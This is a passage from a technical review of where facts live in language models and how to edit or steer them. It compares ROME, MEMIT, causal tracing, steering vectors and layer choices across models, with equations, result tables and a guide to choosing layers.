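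*Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers a useful criterion for the probes, although it studied how categories of words become decodable during training, not across layers. It counted a category as decodable only once accuracy had been at least 55%, and at least five percentage points above its starting value, for three checkpoints in a row. For layers, the equivalent starting value is the accuracy at the embeddings. Measuring the rise from that value prevents a product name that reveals its maker from counting as early recall, and requiring three layers in a row excludes isolated spikes.

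The paper also compared its probes with probes trained on shuffled labels, and kept variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", in the same half of the data. For products, the same precaution would put all versions of the Walkman in either the training set or the test set. Every comparison should include the majority baseline and one that predicts each attribute from the other two.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat the analysis at thresholds from, say, 20% to 80% of the possible improvement over the baseline. To check whether a gap of one or two layers is meaningful, they can resample the products many times and count how often the order stays the same. If the category comes first at every threshold, with both word orders, in nearly all samples and in several models, that would be strong evidence for a fixed order. If the order changes with the threshold, they should report a pair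 of curves instead of a ranking.

The three measurements may also disagree. Patching a single early layer could be sufficient for all three attributes even if they become readable at different later layers, perhaps because the model only has to identify the product when it processes the name. The order in which a probe finds the attributes would then be weak evidence of the order in which the model needs them.

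## Choosing the layer and position for an edit or a steering vector

Suppose someone wants a model to answer "Samsung" instead of "Apple" when asked who makes the iPhone. They can edit the model's weights, which changes its behaviour on every later prompt, or add a steering vector to a hidden state during a run without changing the weights. Either way, they must choose a layer and a position. If "Apple" becomes readable at "iPhone" in layer 10, that layer looks like the obvious place to intervene.

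This inference assumes that the sublayers around layer 10 wrote "Apple" into the state, that their weights store the fact, and that the best way to change a fact is to change the weights that store it. The last assumption is the weakest because later layers can overwrite what earlier ones wrote, so an edit might work in a layer that had nothing to do with the original fact.

### Writing a fact into one layer

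Meng and colleagues relied on this inference when they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They had used causal tracing to single out the middle MLP sublayers at the last token of the name, so they rewrote the weights of one such sublayer to see whether the fact would change.

ROME treats the second matrix of the MLP, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the name, and the value Wk is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The edited matrix has to return a new value v* for the iPhone's key k* while changing as little as possible for other keys. This problem has an exact solution:

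Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active, and which tend to be active together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

An invented example shows what C does. Suppose an MLP has two neurons and a single output number, the push towards "Samsung". With W = (0, 1) and k* = (1, 1), the output for the iPhone is 1, and the edit has to raise it to 6. If the first neuron is active much more often than the second, C might have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and Λ = 5 / 1.25 = 4. The update is (1, 4) and the new matrix is (1, 5), which gives the iPhone an output of 6. For another name that activates only the first neuron, the output rises from 0 to 1. Without C, the update would have been (2.5, 2.5), and the output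 for that name would have risen to 2.5. The formula therefore puts most of the change on the neuron that other text rarely activates.

To find k*, Meng and colleagues average the activations over 50 short random texts that end with the name. They find v* by gradient descent, looking for an MLP output at "iPhone" that makes "Samsung" probable after "The iPhone is made by". The objective also penalises any change in the model's predictions after "The iPhone is a", which is meant to preserve the basic nature of the entity, including its category.

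They tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset in which each record pairs a true fact with a false one to insert. The table shows some of their results for single edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the new answer became more probable than the true one. The last shows how often the true answer remained more probable than the new one for similar entities that the edit should not affect.

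| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the name, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18 of 48, close to the peak in causal tracing. Editing late attention sublayers instead tended to make the model repeat the new answer without treating it as a fact. The researchers took the agreement between tracing and editing as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But both results are averages over many facts, and they can peak at the same layer even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help in editing it.

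ROME's edits also work in only one direction. The new value appears only when the prompt contains the subject's name, so an edit at "iPhone" that changes the maker to Samsung would not make the model complete "A phone made by Samsung is the" with "iPhone". That would take a second edit with a different key.

### Spreading the change over several layers

ROME was built to insert one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. They again used causal tracing, on 501 facts in GPT-J, but chose a range of layers instead of one. Freezing the MLPs above a restored state had less effect when that state was after layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8.

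For each new fact, MEMIT first computes the state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. At each layer, the update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys for all the new facts, and R contains the difference between the values the keys should return and the values they return now. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME but includes a constant factor that sets how strongly to protect existing associations. Editing a layer changes the input to the layers above it, so MEMIT collects the keys and hidden states again before editing the next layer.

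After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the true one on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. For similar entities, the true answer was still more likely 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, scored about 50% on all three measures. It did well up to 10 edits but was getting worse at 32.

This comparison favours MEMIT partly because it inserted all the facts together. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, using a random 2,000 CounterFact examples. The score for similar entities fell steadily, and the model eventually suffered catastrophic forgetting. MEMIT still did better than ROME on most measures. The paper conjectures that a model stores a fact in several layers, so forcing the whole change into one of them makes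 the model less stable. The number of layers edited may therefore matter more for a long series of edits than for a single one.

### Testing the inference fact by fact

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits at layer 6 should work best for facts that tracing locates at layer 6. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing located many of them outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

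They applied ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

If an edit raises the probability of "Samsung" from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is the increase of 0.95 divided by the largest possible increase, 0.98, or about 0.97. For each fact and layer, this score was compared with the share of the original probability recovered by restoring five adjacent MLP outputs in a noisy run.

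At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

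ROME does not require a careful choice of layer, even though the layer explains 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the explained variance must therefore come from the failure of edits at layer 28. At the other layers, success on the original prompt is so close to the maximum that little variation is left for tracing to predict.

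Tracing predicts the other scores little better, even though they avoid this ceiling. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success on paraphrases, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. For similar entities, the figures were 1.1% and 1.5%. So most of the variation in how well an edit generalises, and in how far it spreads to other entities, depends on something other than the layer or the tracing result.

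Hase and colleagues also checked whether their editing task was too different from tracing. ROME inserts a false answer, whereas tracing restores a true one after adding noise to the name. They designed four variants of the editing task that change the input, the target or the objective. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite scores the layer explains alone and together with tracing.

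| Task | ROME, layer alone | ROME, with tracing | Fine-tuning five layers, layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Insert the answer the model gives when the name is noisy | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Make the true answer less probable | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Make the true answer more probable | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
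| Make the true answer more probable when the name is noisy | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The largest gain, 3.2 percentage points, is in the last task, which also uses a noisy name. Hase and colleagues attribute the gain to the noise, because changing the target or the direction of the edit made little difference. This fits the concern that noise affects the results of causal tracing. It suggests that tracing partly measures which layers can compensate for a noisy name, which is of little use for editing a fact when the name is intact.

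Hase and colleagues got similar results with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and with a method that sets states to zero instead of restoring them. Even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, the layer and tracing together explained only 0.2 percentage points more than the layer alone. However, the evidence comes from two old models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, and from short English statements or questions about simple facts.

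For token position, however, Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped reveal the importance of the last token of the name, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They add that nobody had yet tested this choice of token for individual facts either.

### Why an edit can work in so many layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer could then override what five or ten others contribute. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

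Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation for why tracing and editing disagree. They found that the name has to pass through several layers before the model can recall a fact, and they propose that an edit succeeds when it intervenes at a necessary step of this processing, whether or not the fact is stored there.

They did not edit any weights, so this remains a hypothesis, and it seems too narrow to explain ROME's results in GPT-J. If edits worked only at necessary steps, they should often fail at layers the model can skip, but ROME had high rewrite scores from layer 1 to layer 25. A skippable layer can still add a vector to the residual stream, and ROME freely adjusts that vector until the answer changes.

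Both sets of results fit a weaker condition, which is that an edit at the name can work as long as later layers still read from that position. The state there must control the output, or at least be able to do so when an unusually strong vector is used. This would also explain the exception at layer 28, since no later layer can read the name after the last MLP. At layer 25, a few attention sublayers remain, and ROME's optimisation can search for a vector that they will use, even if they would ordinarily take little from the name at that depth.

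One could test the two explanations by running Hochman and colleagues' path search and ROME on the same facts. If edits generalise better at layers on the path than at layers the name can skip, that supports their proposal. If edits generalise equally well at both until the model stops reading the name, continued access is the better explanation.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues report more favourable results for localisation. They restricted training to different sets of components and compared what happened to the edited or removed facts. They chose some sets by finding components with a large effect on the output, and others by analysing which MLPs look up the fact. Changes to the look-up MLPs held up better across question formats, were harder to reverse by retraining, and had fewer side effects.

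This does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because the two studies use different criteria to evaluate edits. Almost any layer may work if the goal is to change the answer to one prompt. But an edit near the output can leave the old fact intact in earlier layers, and the model might still retrieve it in response to another question. Localisation may therefore be more useful for making an edit robust than for making it succeed on a single prompt.

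### Changing the maker but not the category

An edit that makes Samsung the maker of the iPhone should not change other facts, such as that the iPhone is a phone. This is difficult for ROME because its key identifies only the name. The edited MLP adds almost the same vector at "iPhone" whether the rest of the prompt is about the maker, the category or the year of release. The vector must therefore raise the probability of "Samsung" when later attention heads extract the maker, but have no effect when they extract other attributes.

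When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, other claims about him changed too. The edited model wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit did not spread to the physicist Robert Millikan, whom the model placed in astronomy both before and after. Some of the changes to Curie may be desirable, since a medical researcher would have different colleagues, but the requested edit did not include the invention of a vaccine.

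CounterFact's standard scores would miss this kind of error, because they are based on other entities with the same relation, not other attributes of the same entity. Hase and colleagues therefore added an essence score. Before each edit, they had GPT-J write five short texts beginning with the name and "is a". They measured how much the edit raised the model's perplexity on these texts, meaning how much less probable the texts became. A score of 1 means no increase, and 0 means an increase of 5 or more.

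Edits at later layers generally preserved the entity better than edits at earlier ones, mostly the opposite of the pattern for the other scores. When Hase and colleagues averaged all four scores, the layers differed less and the best results moved slightly towards the middle of the network. A layer chosen only for how well it changes the answer may therefore be too early if the edit should also preserve the category.

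A possible reason is that by the later layers, attention has already copied some information about the entity to other positions, where an edit at the name can no longer affect it. But the essence score is a rough measure, because it partly penalizes changes that the experimenter wanted. For example, a successful edit should make "The iPhone is a smartphone made by Apple" less probable. A late edit could also score well because it changes less of the model's knowledge.

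Facts about which company owns a product seem hard to edit well, even by the usual scores. Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on 27 relations and found a trade-off between generalisation and specificity for some of them, including "product owned by company". Edits that carried over well to new wordings of the question tended to affect other products too.

The most direct test of selectivity is *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues. Each entity in it has several attributes, and an intervention is scored on whether it changes the chosen attribute and whether it leaves the others unchanged. In Llama 2 7B, the best-scoring method learned which directions in the hidden state to swap by training on both requirements together.

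Choosing the right layer is not enough to change only the iPhone's maker. Replacing the whole state at "iPhone" with the state at "PlayStation" would change the maker to Sony, but it would also change the product from a phone to a console. A selective intervention has to replace only the part of the state that determines the maker, and at some layers that part may not be separable from the rest.

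It also helps to decide in advance which other attributes should change with the edited one. Otherwise, if an edit changes the iPhone's manufacturer to Samsung and the predicted operating system is no longer iOS, one cannot tell whether the second change is a side effect or a sensible consequence.

### Steering at different depths

Steering vectors provide some evidence about which layer to choose at the final position. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal built two kinds of vector. A relation vector is the average difference between prompts that share an entity but ask different questions, such as the capital and the official language of France. An entity vector is the difference between two prompts that ask the same question about different entities. The table shows the fraction of cases in which adding each vector at full strength produced the intended answer.

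| Model | Relation vector, middle layers | Entity vector, middle layers | Relation vector, late layers | Entity vector, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.626 | 0.065 | 0.612 | 0.867 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 0.162 | 0.589 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.620 | 0.009 | 0.407 | 0.430 |
| Phi-2 | 0.682 | 0.253 | 0.764 | 0.859 |

Random vectors succeeded in at most 1.5% of cases. In the middle layers, relation vectors worked far better than entity vectors in every model. In late layers, entity vectors worked better, though only barely in Qwen2.5-3B. Relation vectors kept much of their effect there, and in Phi-2 they became slightly more effective. An edit to change which question the model answers can therefore start in the middle layers, but swapping the entity at this position requires a later layer.

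Agarwal presents this as an independent check on the patching experiments, but for entity vectors it may be almost the same test, because adding the full difference between two states amounts to a patch. The relation vectors are averages over many prompts, so their success is better evidence that a reusable direction exists. Because the two kinds of vector are built differently, the two columns for the middle layers are also less comparable than they look.

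Agarwal suggests that weight edits at different depths might likewise affect different stages of recall, but did not test any. The steering results are a poor guide to where ROME should edit, because ROME takes its key from the name, where the state can still control the answer in the same middle layers. A recommendation to use middle layers should therefore also specify the token position.

The earlier *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) edits the weights for a relation. It applied causal tracing to the words for the relation, chose the fifth MLP layer on that basis, and made a rank-one update there. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is an unreliable guide to which layer to edit for entities, so this choice of layer needs its own comparison with other layers.

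### Layer choices in other models

A layer that works in one model is often a poor choice in another. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested this for two kinds of steering vector in up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both are meant to capture a task from a few examples, such as "France: Paris", and make the model perform it without the examples. A task vector is the hidden state at one layer after the model has read the examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads.

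The 11 tasks included naming a country's capital, turning verbs into the past tense, and translating words. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer and compared the best result with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that reached a given fraction of that accuracy.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
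| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. For task vectors, the best layer was often far better than the average one, so using a layer number from another model could easily lose most of the effect. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, so size may help.

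The number of attention heads needed also varied. For capitals in Mistral-7B v0.3, function vectors had no useful effect until they included 128 heads, and they kept improving up to 512. The default for models of this size is at most 16. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the models' layer counts, head counts, vocabulary sizes or other design choices that explained the differences.

They found a similar problem with DoLa, a method that uses the logit lens to make answers more factual. DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, assuming that the model adds facts gradually. On one test of factual accuracy, it raised the first Llama 7B's score from 58% to 63%, but Llama 3 8B stayed at 76% and Pythia 6.9B fell from 51% to 48%. Choosing the earlier layer from a different part of the network hardly changed this pattern. In the models they examined,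 the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with earlier ones could not distinguish them.

None of these experiments edited facts about entities, but the layers chosen for published fact edits also vary. By default, ROME edits layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL (about 38% of depth) and layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J (about 21%). Scaling the GPT-2 XL choice to GPT-J would give layer 10 or 11. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) kept MEMIT's layers 3 to 8 for GPT-J but used layers 5 to 10 for LLaMA.

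Recent work still often takes its layers or methods from these early papers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) used MEMIT to represent all methods that locate a fact before editing it. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL. It edited the default layer from the EasyEdit software library, without causal tracing, and took the key from the last token of a phrase describing an action. A default chosen for facts about entities may not suit such phrases, so a weak result could be due to the layer as much as the method.

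Trying several layers directly is more reliable than causal tracing and need not take longer. On a single graphics card, Hase and colleagues needed about eight hours to test one editing method at eight layers of GPT-J on 652 facts. Causal tracing on the same facts took about twelve hours. The experimenter should choose the layer on one set of entities and report results on another, because the best of many layers will look better on the data used to select it than it really is.

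### Matching the intervention to the goal

The table gives starting points for such a search. The depths are rough, and most come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For a weight edit, "position" means the token that supplies the key. Rows marked "inference" combine results from experiments that did not test the stated goal directly.

| Goal | Position | Rough depth to try first | Supporting evidence | Check to run | Status |
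|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change everything the model recalls about an entity | Last token of the name | First quarter | Yona and colleagues activated single neurons in early layers of Qwen2.5-7B and often restored correct answers about the matching entity | Ask about many unrelated attributes, and about other entities whose names end in the same word | Inference: the injection tests covered only two questions per entity, and the effect was weak in other model families |
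| Change one attribute, such as the maker | Last token of the name | From about 10% to 40%, then later layers if other attributes change | Meng and colleagues for ROME and MEMIT; Hase and colleagues for success across most layers and better preservation in later ones | Test paraphrases, similar products, and the category and other attributes of the same product | Tested for changing the answer; inference for leaving the category intact |
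| Change which question the model answers | Final position | Middle layers | *Relation Before Entity*: relation vectors succeeded in 62–77% of cases | Take the vector from prompts about other entities, and confirm that the answer still concerns the original one | Tested for steering in four models; inference for weight edits |
| Change only the answer to this prompt | Final position | Late layers, after the entity takes control | *Relation Before Entity*: entity vectors succeeded in 43–95% of cases | Ask the same question in other words without the vector, and confirm that the old answer returns | Tested for steering in four models; inference for weight edits |
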